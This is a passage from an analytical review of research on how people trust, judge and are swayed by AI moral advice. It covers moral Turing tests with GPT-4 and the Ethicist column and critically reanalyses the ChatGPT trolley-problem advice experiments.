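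The gap may reverse in some places. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in which participants in India trusted the capacities of human experts more, while participants from OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, trusted those of AI more. Despite this difference in trust, neither group showed much preference for relying on one kind of expert over the other.

### Religious engagement and the tone of advice

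*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI. In two preregistered surveys, 695 Americans rated how religious they were and reported how often they prayed, attended services and asked a chatbot for moral advice. People who rated themselves as more religious consulted chatbots more often, as did people who prayed and attended services more. Even so, Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle, and an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch after a public backlash.

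Zheng and colleagues also asked how often participants sought moral advice from 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. Religious participants consulted these more often too, and this tendency accounted for most of the link between religiosity and seeking moral advice from chatbots. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part. So religious people may turn to AI mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general.

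The evidence is correlational, and the way the surveys measured these habits could have inflated the link. Participants reported how often they prayed, consulted chatbots and consulted other sources on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Someone who tends to choose high answers would therefore appear to pray often and consult chatbots often. The surveys also measured how often people ask for advice, and someone can ask a chatbot every day without giving its answers much weight.

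An advisor's manner also affects how people judge it. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Participants spent about six minutes talking with a chatbot about personal stress. The chatbot was warm with some of them, using emojis and expressions of care, and formal and efficient with others. They then read a dilemma in which either lives or lesser harms were at stake. The chatbot recommended either accepting a harm to prevent a greater one or refusing to cause harm at all.

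Tone alone made little difference to how moral the chatbot seemed. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and capacity for moral emotion in the formal one, particularly if it recommended harming one person to save several. They also saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that recommended this trade-off. Zhang suggests that they took the recommendation as a sign of concern for the people it would save, whereas British participants seem to have imagined a cold calculator.

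The experiment had eight combinations of tone, severity and kind of advice, with two options for each, and about 56 people in each combination. That is few people for establishing that the best tone depends on the stakes and on the advice. The experiment also had no human advisor, so it cannot show whether choosing the right tone would close the gap in trust between AI and human advisors.

### From low trust to low influence

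These ratings may not predict how much AI moral advice influences people. In a standard psychological model, people judge whether someone is trustworthy, form an attitude of trust, and then act on it. Everett and colleagues point out that one step often does not lead to the next. Much of the research they review found people who said they trusted an AI system but did not use it.

In the cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI advisors less than human ones, but their judgments still moved toward the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues report a similar shift after advice from humans. Landes and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday dilemmas.

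Trust in AI advisors was low only compared with trust in human advisors, which partly explains why people still took their advice. The British participants tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint, and people can reasonably take advice from a source they trust moderately. The trust ratings were also about the advisor in general, while the judgments were about one recommendation in one case, which people can assess for themselves. Everett and colleagues note that some researchers would call such a change in judgment persuasion rather than trust.

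A weaker inference is that people should follow AI advice at least somewhat less, given that they trust it less. The data are less decisive here, because a modest gap in trust may produce a very small gap in influence:

difference in influence = gap in trust × effect of trust on influence

If the gap in trust across the 12 countries was 0.4 standard deviations, as in Britain, and each standard deviation of trust increases the judgment shift by 0.2 standard deviations, AI advice would move people only 0.08 standard deviations less than human advice. A study of a few hundred people would usually miss a difference that small. With 6,896 people in two equal groups, the chance of detecting it would be somewhat better than 80%. If each standard deviation of trust instead increased the shift by 0.5, the difference would be 0.2, and a study of that size would almost always detect it. Similar shifts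 after human and AI advice are therefore good evidence against a strong effect of trust on influence, but they do not rule out a weak one.

Stated trust did match influence in another respect, as participants' judgments moved more toward AI advice when it was deontological, and people generally trust deontological advisors more. Trust may have made that advice more persuasive, but people could also have trusted the advisor because they found the advice convincing. Before there was research on AI advisors, Bostyn and Roets reported a similar asymmetry in 2017, with people conforming to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones. The asymmetry may therefore have more to do with how people respond to a moral rule than with who states it.

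Wolff found a similar pattern in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In one of its four studies, participants made a moral decision, received advice from a human or an AI, and decided again. They often changed their choice when the advice opposed it, and in sacrificial dilemmas those who had first chosen the utilitarian option did so more often. None of the four studies found a meaningful difference between human and AI advice, but people who found the advice more helpful were more likely to change their minds. This suggests that ratings of a particular piece of advice are a better guide to its influence than ratings of the advisor. However, people who have just changed their minds also have a motive to call the advice helpful.

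## Blind comparisons of human and AI moral reasoning

In most research on trust, participants knew, or had to guess, whether a human or a machine had given the advice. Other researchers have hidden the source to find out what people think of AI moral reasoning from the text alone. In these comparisons, LLMs have usually done at least as well as humans, including a professional ethicist.

### The moral Turing test

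The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. In the moral version, the questions are about right and wrong. One attraction of the test is that researchers can run it without first settling which ethical theory is correct.

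When a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their moral answers, the machine could fail by being better than the human. If a person admits that he might keep a lost wallet and the machine always says it would return one, the judge will easily spot the machine. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version of the test, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if the judge considers its answers no worse than the human's.

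A machine can pass one test and fail the other, because the first is about whether the answers differ and the second is about which are better. The difficulty of the comparative test depends on the human the machine is compared with, and both tests rely on the judge's own view of morality. Passing was not meant to prove that a machine reasons perfectly. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Allen and his co-authors argued that perfect moral reasoning might be beyond any machine.

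### GPT-4 and philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believe was the first systematic trial of either test. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, wrote the AI answers. The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who were asked to explain in a few sentences why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

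The researchers paired the best student answer about each act with GPT-4's first answer. They corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion" from both. The participants were a representative sample of American adults, 299 according to the abstract and 286 in the analysis. They read each pair without labels and answered ten questions about it, such as which author was more virtuous, choosing one answer or "no preference". When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested a machine.

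On each question, a participant's score could run from −10 (preferring the student in every pair) to 10 (preferring GPT-4 in every pair). (The paper uses the opposite signs.)

| Question | Average lead for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| More fair | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |

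These leads are highly statistically significant but not large. A participant who always picked a side would match the average lead by choosing GPT-4 about 5.6 times out of 10 on virtue and 6.5 times out of 10 on intelligence. The paper reports a large effect size for overall quality (*r* = 0.64), but that figure mostly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 rather than how strongly they did.

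GPT-4's answers and the students' did not differ significantly in how biased, emotional or compassionate their writers seemed. The result for compassion is striking because Bigman and Gray's participants credited machines with almost no capacity to feel. Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it scored well on rationality and intelligence but not on emotion or compassion. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4's answers did not seem significantly less compassionate than the students'.

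Participants then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and went through the pairs again to identify it. They were right 71% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 82% across the pairs. Four in five participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test despite passing the comparative one. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

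### Why people could identify the better-rated answers

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. A participant who knew that a machine had written one of two answers could reasonably guess that it was the one that seemed more polished.

Some of the results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for the moral transgressions than for the breaches of convention, but participants identified it slightly more often for the breaches of convention (about 73% against 70%). If quality had been the main clue, the moral transgressions should have been easier. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only five acts of each kind.

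Length was another possible clue, since GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. About 70% of participants said the answers differed in length, and as many mentioned word choice. In their own words, 68% remarked at least once that the computer's answer was more rational or less emotional, which is also what people expect of machines. These explanations may be rationalisations, since participants gave them after guessing. But a single model wrote all ten machine answers, and a recurring tone is easy to notice over ten pairs.

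How well people detect AI-written text also depends on who wrote the human text. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) cites earlier research in which people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional advice columnists. Like LLMs, columnists and their editors produce fluent, well-organised prose, which undergraduates writing a few sentences for a course usually don't.

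At the end of Aharoni and colleagues' survey, participants rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62). The same people had just preferred GPT-4's answers when they believed that humans had written them, but nobody told them that they had preferred an AI's answers, and they may not have realised it.

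### Style, substance and agreement

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, the same journal as the experiment, argues that LLMs seem morally superior because of the style of their language. If that is right, people did prefer GPT-4's answers, but their preference reveals little about how well GPT-4 reasons about morality.

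The original experiment can't rule this out. Aharoni and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 600 characters but left its answers about a quarter longer than the students' to keep them close to what a user would see. They also concede that style and content are hard to separate. In the pair of answers about a robbery, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the threat violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

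Both answers condemn the robbery. GPT-4's more formal vocabulary is a matter of style, but its appeal to the victim's rights also explains why the threat is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Showing that style alone explains the ratings would require evidence that they change when the wording changes but the reasons stay the same.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, come closer to testing this. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two OpenAI models of 2022, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The scenarios were non-moral, impersonal like the switch version of the trolley problem, or personal like the footbridge version. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, earning five cents for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the answer.

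Participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. Answers that were long, had no typos or avoided the first person made them suspect a machine, but none of these features predicted whether they agreed with an answer.

That is evidence against the simplest version of the stylistic critique, in which people approve of whatever is longest and cleanest. It is weaker evidence against a narrower version, in which polish can make an answer's author seem more intelligent even when it doesn't make readers agree more. GPT-4's largest lead over the students was in ratings of intelligence.

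Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the davinci-002 answers to be shorter and include typos, and showed them to 77 new participants. These participants found it harder to identify the machine's answers, though they still did better than chance. They did not prefer the machine's answers in the personal dilemmas, which the researchers take as a sign that linguistic quality matters. However, earlier participants had not significantly preferred the original davinci-002 answers in those dilemmas either. They had significantly preferred only the davinci-003 answers, which the researchers did not have rewritten.

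A more likely reason for davinci-003's success in the personal dilemmas is that it endorsed the sacrifice less often than the human respondents did. Participants tended to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", which are typical of cost-benefit arguments, and to agree with answers that mentioned murder.

A machine can earn this kind of agreement without reasoning well. Suppose that a proportion *p* of people, more than half, think an act is wrong, and a machine always says that it is wrong. A randomly chosen reader will agree with the machine with probability *p*. The same reader will agree with a randomly chosen human with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because sometimes the human holds the minority view. The machine's advantage is therefore:

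*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

If 70% of people think an act is wrong and a machine only repeats that majority view, readers will agree with the machine 70% of the time and with a randomly chosen person 58% of the time. The machine has this kind of advantage unless people are unanimous or evenly divided. Agreement tends to raise other ratings, as Myers and Everett found when they measured trust.

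Garcia and colleagues also report that participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. The researchers call this an anti-AI bias. But participants formed these beliefs while reading the answers, so disagreeing with an answer may have led them to believe a machine wrote it. Someone who expects machines to reason badly about morality will tend to attribute an answer they dislike to a machine.

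### GPT-4o and a newspaper ethicist

Beating the average person, or a first-year student, is not a high standard for a moral advisor. Two research teams have compared LLMs with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran two studies for *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The first compared moral explanations from a GPT model with those of ordinary Americans. People rated the model's explanations as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, though the differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column, The Ethicist.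 They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but found no significant difference in nuance.

The preprint's title used "outperforms" to compare GPT-4o with the expert, but the published title uses "rivals", which suits small differences better. The choice of dilemmas is also a problem. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended. The model could have learned from Appiah's replies, or from readers' reactions to them, before answering the same letters.

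Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School avoided this problem in their autumn 2023 pilot study by using GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that appeared after its release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a style guide, so that readers would compare the advice rather than the prose. The three panels were 100 people from Prolific, an online survey platform; 69 Wharton MBA students; and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), of whom 17 responded.

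Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points in his favour to 0.48 in the machine's. Others saw both replies to a dilemma, without labels, and chose the more useful one:

| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | Significantly different from 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | Yes |
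| Experts | 55.5% | No |
| MBA students | 51.3% | No |
| All together | 57% | Yes |

The two results are compatible, even though only the choices showed a difference. A 57% preference is about what one would expect if opinions of the two replies differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the confidence interval for the ratings includes a difference of that size. Choosing between two replies side by side is a more sensitive test than rating one alone.

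The expert panel is the most valuable part of the study, because the other participants might miss subtle flaws in an argument. It is also the weakest statistically, because only 11 experts chose between replies. The confidence interval for the rate of choosing GPT-4 runs from about 34% to about 75%, which is consistent with a clear preference either way.

Neither team could completely separate the quality of the advice from the quality of the writing. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged substance and delivery together. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose makes it less likely that people simply preferred chatbots' style, but the model could imitate him and still sound smoother or more reassuring. Appiah also writes for readers who want an interesting column, and he may take a less popular position than a chatbot would.

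### Preferences before and after reading the advice

In the main study, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would choose AI advice after seeing its quality. They randomly assigned 642 online participants to three groups and showed each person five of the 20 dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both replies and chose the more useful one. One of these groups also saw labels identifying the source of each reply.

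| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without labels | 53.7% |

The rise from 27% to 47% is the paper's main evidence that aversion eases with exposure, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also answered different questions. The first group chose whom to ask, while the second chose which text was more useful. A person might find the chatbot's reply more useful this time and still want to take the next problem to a human. A cleaner test would have people read the labelled replies to several dilemmas and then choose whom to ask about a new one.

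The effect also varied between dilemmas, and in four of them people chose the AI less often after reading its reply. These tended to be less emotional dilemmas, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear instructions in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

The comparison between the two groups that read the replies is much sounder, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. The AI did about 7 percentage points worse with the labels. Because the researchers assigned the information about the source, it can't be a by-product of readers' opinions of the text, as it could in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues. The published coefficients imply that labelling raised the rating of Appiah's advice by about 0.24 points out of 7 and lowered the AI's by about 0.15. Much of the effect may therefore come from respect for a human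 expert rather than dislike of machines.

Without labels, participants in the second study split almost evenly, choosing GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time. Online participants in the pilot had chosen GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time on the same dilemmas, but the second study was larger, so its figure is the better estimate of the public's preference. The near-even split makes it hard to attribute the first group's reluctance to the quality of the advice they would have received.

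### Newer models

The most recent model in these comparisons is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Publication dates can be misleading, since Garcia and colleagues tested models from 2022 in a paper published in August 2026. Recent research on LLMs and morality has often addressed other questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, for instance, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,618 dilemmas to test how closely models' judgments match people's.

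Newer models would probably earn ratings at least as high, given how much LLMs have improved at writing and reasoning. Participants identified davinci-003 more often than the less advanced davinci-002, partly because its answers were pedantic and tended to repeat the question. It is harder to predict whether people would still recognise newer models, because developers have since changed how their models write and users have had years to learn what chatbots sound like.

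*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A favourable rating of GPT-4 in 2023 therefore may not apply to the model ChatGPT uses today, even if both write equally well.

### Perceived quality and correctness

Ratings of moral advice are evidence of its quality only to the extent that the raters can recognise good advice. Removing the source labels stops raters from marking an answer down because it came from a machine, but it doesn't make them better judges of ethics.

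Easy and hard cases each limit what blind comparisons can show. Almost everyone knows that armed robbery is wrong, so when two answers both condemn it, people can only rate how well each explains the verdict. In a hard case, the answers may differ in ways that matter, but people are less able to tell which is right and may judge by fluency, confidence or agreement with what they already thought. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about claims of AI's ethical skill because the questions put to The Ethicist are so difficult.

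Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A reader's impression of a few paragraphs is a poor measure of that ability. Comparing a model's verdicts with the public's is also a weak test, since the public can be wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs, published between 2020 and 2025, and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

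Consistency is easier to check because it doesn't require agreement on the right answer. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two morally equivalent cases, at least one verdict must be wrong. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found such errors. LLMs favoured doing nothing over acting, and they answered "no" more often than "yes" even when rephrasing the question left the situation logically identical.

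LLMs can also miss changes in meaning that affect people's moral judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that LLMs matched people's judgments on a set of 30 scenarios, but matched them less closely when the researchers reworded the scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. For example, people think it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. The paper argues that LLMs generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. If so, good answers to familiar dilemmas would be a poor guide to how they handle unfamiliar ones.

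Blind comparisons are badly suited to detecting whether a model's moral advice changes when a question is reworded, because participants see only one answer to each dilemma. People who ask a chatbot about their own problems usually see only one answer too. The reply may be thoughtful, balanced and better written than anything a friend would write, but a small change in the question might have produced an equally good argument for the opposite course.

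## ChatGPT's contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that it would argue both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed its answers to people who then judged a version of the trolley problem. Most participants who read advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of pushing a stranger off a footbridge, while most who read advice against it did not.

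### Six answers to the same question

The researchers asked ChatGPT questions such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They varied the wording but not the substance, and began a new conversation each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Some answers defended the sacrifice and others condemned it, and the researchers kept three of each.

This shows that ChatGPT had no settled position, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT contradicted itself or that the wording was responsible. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so ChatGPT might have given opposite answers to the same question. The question was also vague. Many people would pull the switch but not push the stranger, so they could only answer that it depends on how the one person dies.

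A week later, 1,851 US residents took a five-minute survey for $1.25. Each read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma and saw a screenshot of one of the six answers. Some read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". The rest read that it came from a moral advisor. All participants then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The two dilemmas, two source labels, two recommendations and three versions of each recommendation made 24 groups.

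After making their judgment, participants had to identify who had advised them and what the advice was. Only 767 of them (41%) got both right. The results cover only these people, as the researchers had specified before collecting the data.

### Judgments after opposite advice

In the footbridge dilemma, the advice changed which side the majority took:

| Source label | Approved after advice in favour | Approved after advice against | Gap |
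|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

The advice also moved judgments in the switch dilemma under both labels (*p* < .001 for each). The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was very roughly 25 points, smaller than in the footbridge dilemma.

In the switch dilemma, knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made no detectable difference to its effect (*p* = .622). In the footbridge dilemma, the advice had 17 points less effect when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when it was attributed to a moral advisor. This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .054), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 34 points. Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew the source, which fits the switch result better than the footbridge result. The experiment shows that ChatGPT's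 advice can have a large effect on people who know its source, but it does not show that the source is irrelevant.

All 24 groups received advice, so the study has no baseline. It also gives limited support to the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgment. If pushing the stranger is wrong, the advice in favour may have made people's judgment worse, but the advice against it did not. The more troubling result is that people's views on whether to kill someone depended on which answer the chatbot happened to give.

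### Awareness of the advice's influence

The researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, which carries the journal publisher's press release, reports this as 80% saying that the statements had not influenced them. The question was narrower than that, since the advice could have made someone more confident, or nearly persuaded them, without changing their judgment.

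The 80% figure doesn't by itself show that people underestimated the advice's influence. However people would have judged without advice, the effects of the two recommendations must add up to the gap between the groups that received them. In the footbridge dilemma, that gap was 38 points under the ChatGPT label, which the advice could have produced by changing an average of 19% of judgments across the two groups. The same calculation gives about 28% for the moral advisor in that dilemma and perhaps 13% for either source in the switch dilemma. Overall, the advice need not have changed more than about a fifth of judgments, which is about the share of participants who said they would have judged differently without it.

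The better evidence comes from what participants said they would have thought without the advice. The question about the sacrifice had only two answers, so the researchers could reconstruct these hypothetical judgments by reversing the answers of everyone who said they would have judged differently. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups given opposite advice should have held similar views beforehand. If participants knew what they would have thought without the advice, their hypothetical judgments should not depend on which advice they read.

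They did depend on the advice, in both dilemmas and under both labels (*p* < .01 in each case). Reversing the answers reduced the gap significantly only for the moral advisor in the footbridge dilemma, where the advice had the largest effect. Participants as a group therefore could not tell how the advice had affected them, and Krügel and colleagues conclude that they had adopted ChatGPT's random stance as their own.

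But if the 20% who did report a change had all followed the advice, reversing their answers would have shrunk the gap by about 40 points, enough to eliminate it under the ChatGPT label. It shrank far less, so many of them had probably gone against the advice. Perhaps the recommendation annoyed them into disagreeing, or they misread the question. Either way, these results are better evidence that people are bad at imagining what they would have thought than that they refuse to admit being influenced.

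Participants were also asked whether the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice. Only 67% thought so, compared with the 80% who said this of themselves. Media researchers call this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that messages influence other people more than oneself. But a person could be right that the advice had changed some other people's minds and not their own. The 79% who considered themselves more ethical than the other participants are clearer evidence of overconfidence, since no more than half of a group can be above its median.

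### Advice with and without an argument

The reasons in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the recommendations, might have persuaded participants. Krügel and colleagues tested this in a second experiment in May 2023, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They used only the footbridge dilemma and two of the original answers, one for and one against the sacrifice. Each answer contained one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Half of the versions kept the argument, and the other half contained only the advice, with its wording unchanged.

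There were eight groups, one for each combination of the two recommendations, the two source labels and the presence or absence of the argument. The results cover the 1,269 people who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

| Source label | Argument | Approved after advice in favour | Approved after advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
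| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The results for the groups given an argument were close to those of the first experiment. Removing the argument made no significant difference under either label. This null result is more informative than most because the samples were fairly large and advice with an argument had slightly less influence than advice without one, contrary to the theory that arguments persuade. A rough calculation from these percentages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −25 to +3 points for the argument's effect on ChatGPT's influence.

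People may still respond to reasons. The main argument for pushing the stranger, that five lives matter more than one, is obvious to anyone who reads the dilemma. The 2023 paper describes ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep. An argument that raised something participants had overlooked might have had more effect.

In the second experiment, Krügel and colleagues again found no significant differences between participants told that the advice came from ChatGPT and those told it came from a moral advisor. However, they tested the advice in favour and the advice against separately, which makes it harder to detect a difference in overall influence. A rough estimate from the published figures, pooling the footbridge results of both experiments, suggests that ChatGPT's advice had about 11 points less effect than the moral advisor's, with a confidence interval of roughly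 3 to 19 points. ChatGPT's advice still moved approval by about 40 to 50 points, so knowing the source probably weakened its influence but left most of it intact.

### Advice as an escape from a dilemma

If the argument made no difference and the source made little, something else must explain why the advice worked so well. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas distress people because every option is bad, so people welcome any recommendation that ends the distress and afterwards look for a respectable reason for having followed it. They are more cautious in the published abstract than in the preprint, writing only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

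The evidence for this rationalisation comes from ratings that participants gave after judging the dilemma. On scales from 0 to 6, they rated the advisor's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice. These are the average ratings from those who followed it:

| Rating | Argument | ChatGPT | Moral advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral authority | Yes | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| Moral authority | No | 2.29 | 2.83 |
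| Plausibility | Yes | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility | No | 3.49 | 3.13 |

People who followed ChatGPT's advice saw the chatbot as less of an authority than others saw the moral advisor, but they found the advice more plausible, even though the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues infer that these people needed to justify following a chatbot and, because they could not appeal to its authority, persuaded themselves that the advice made sense.

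The researchers consider and reject the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible. They argue that random assignment should have made the groups equally likely to find the same text plausible. But the table leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, and random assignment does not guarantee that the people who followed ChatGPT resemble those who followed the moral advisor.

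People may follow a respected advisor without thinking much about the advice, but follow a chatbot only if the advice convinces them. ChatGPT's followers would then rate the advice as more plausible than the advisor's followers would, even if nobody rationalised. People who rejected the advice should also find it less plausible when it came from ChatGPT. The published averages imply that they did. When the advice included an argument, they rated it about 0.6 points lower if it was attributed to ChatGPT than if it was attributed to the advisor. Rationalisation could explain that too, since people may also want to justify ignoring advice. Asking some participants to rate the plausibility of the advice before they judged the dilemma would help separate the two explanations.

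Stronger evidence for rationalisation is that the argument made the advice seem more plausible but no more influential. Among all participants, the argument raised the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice from 3.29 to 3.95 and that of the moral advisor's from 3.12 to 3.76. If plausibility persuaded people, advice with an argument should have influenced them more than advice without one.

Even so, the experiment provides little direct evidence that participants followed the advice to escape distress. The researchers did not measure whether participants felt distressed by the dilemma or relieved by the advice, or include an easier dilemma for comparison. Landes and colleagues later found that advice also shifts judgments in everyday dilemmas, which are presumably less distressing than deciding whether to push someone to his death.

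### Anchoring and demand effects

Anchoring could explain why a bare recommendation worked as well as a reasoned one. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of the first paper, reproduces the questionnaire, which shows the dilemma, the advice and the answer options on the same screen. Participants had just read that sacrificing one person was right, or that it was wrong, when they chose between those two answers. No group saw the same sentence presented as the result of a coin toss, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from participants treating it as advice. If the label did change the influence of the advice in the footbridge dilemma, anchoring is not the whole explanation, because the sentence was equally prominent under both labels.

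Some participants may also have followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Each person saw only one recommendation, so they could not easily guess that others had received the opposite one. But showing people a recommendation and immediately asking for their opinion makes it fairly obvious that the recommendation matters to the study. Agreeing with it also had no consequences for them, because the dilemma was hypothetical.

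Participants' reports of how they would have judged without the advice are weak evidence against deliberate compliance. Someone who knowingly gave the answer the researchers wanted would have known that they would have answered differently without the advice. Few of those who followed the advice seem to have reported this, though they may have been embarrassed to admit it.

### Participants who failed the final questions

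The exclusions are a bigger problem, especially in the first experiment, where 59% of participants failed at least one of the two questions. The researchers reasonably wanted to study only people who had understood the advice and knew its source. But they asked these questions after participants had judged the dilemma, so the judgment could affect who remained in the analysis.

Participants who disagree with a recommendation, or barely read it, may later assume that it matched their own opinion. They then misreport the advice and are excluded, while participants who make the same assumption after agreeing with the advice report it correctly and are kept. The exclusions would then exaggerate the influence of the advice, and could even make it seem influential when it had no effect.

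Suppose 100 people read advice in favour of the sacrifice and 100 read advice against it. The advice changes no one's mind, and 50 people in each group approve of the sacrifice. Suppose also that 56% of those whose judgment matches the advice pass the final questions, but only 28% of the others do. After the researchers exclude the 58% of participants who fail, 28 people who approve and 14 who disapprove will remain in the group that read advice in favour, so approval will appear to be 67%. In the other group it will appear to be 33%. The researchers would find a gap of 33 points even though the advice had no effect.

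Nobody knows whether passing depended on agreement nearly this much. The researchers specified the exclusions in advance, which protects against choosing the rule that produces the best result, but not against this bias. Comparing everyone who received one recommendation with everyone who received the other, regardless of their answers to the final questions, would remove it. This comparison might show a smaller effect because some people had paid no attention, but the difference between the groups would be due to the advice.

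### A replication in Japan with a no-advice group

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added the missing baseline. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan judged both dilemmas without advice. Half (50.5%) approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. The next month, another 1,814 people each faced one of four problems, including these two, with advice attributed to ChatGPT or an expert. GPT-4 had written all the advice, and Ikeda chose opposing texts that students had rated about equally persuasive.

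In the switch dilemma, judgments moved in the direction of the advice, regardless of its stated source. In the footbridge dilemma, approval did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .306). With about 110 people in each group, a gap as large as the 38 or 55 points in the American study would have been easy to detect.

The no-advice group is an imperfect baseline because its members took part in a separate survey a few weeks earlier and judged the switch dilemma before the footbridge one, which could have influenced their second answer. But that cannot explain the footbridge result. If the advice had influenced people, those who read opposite recommendations would have judged differently from each other, whatever the no-advice group thought.

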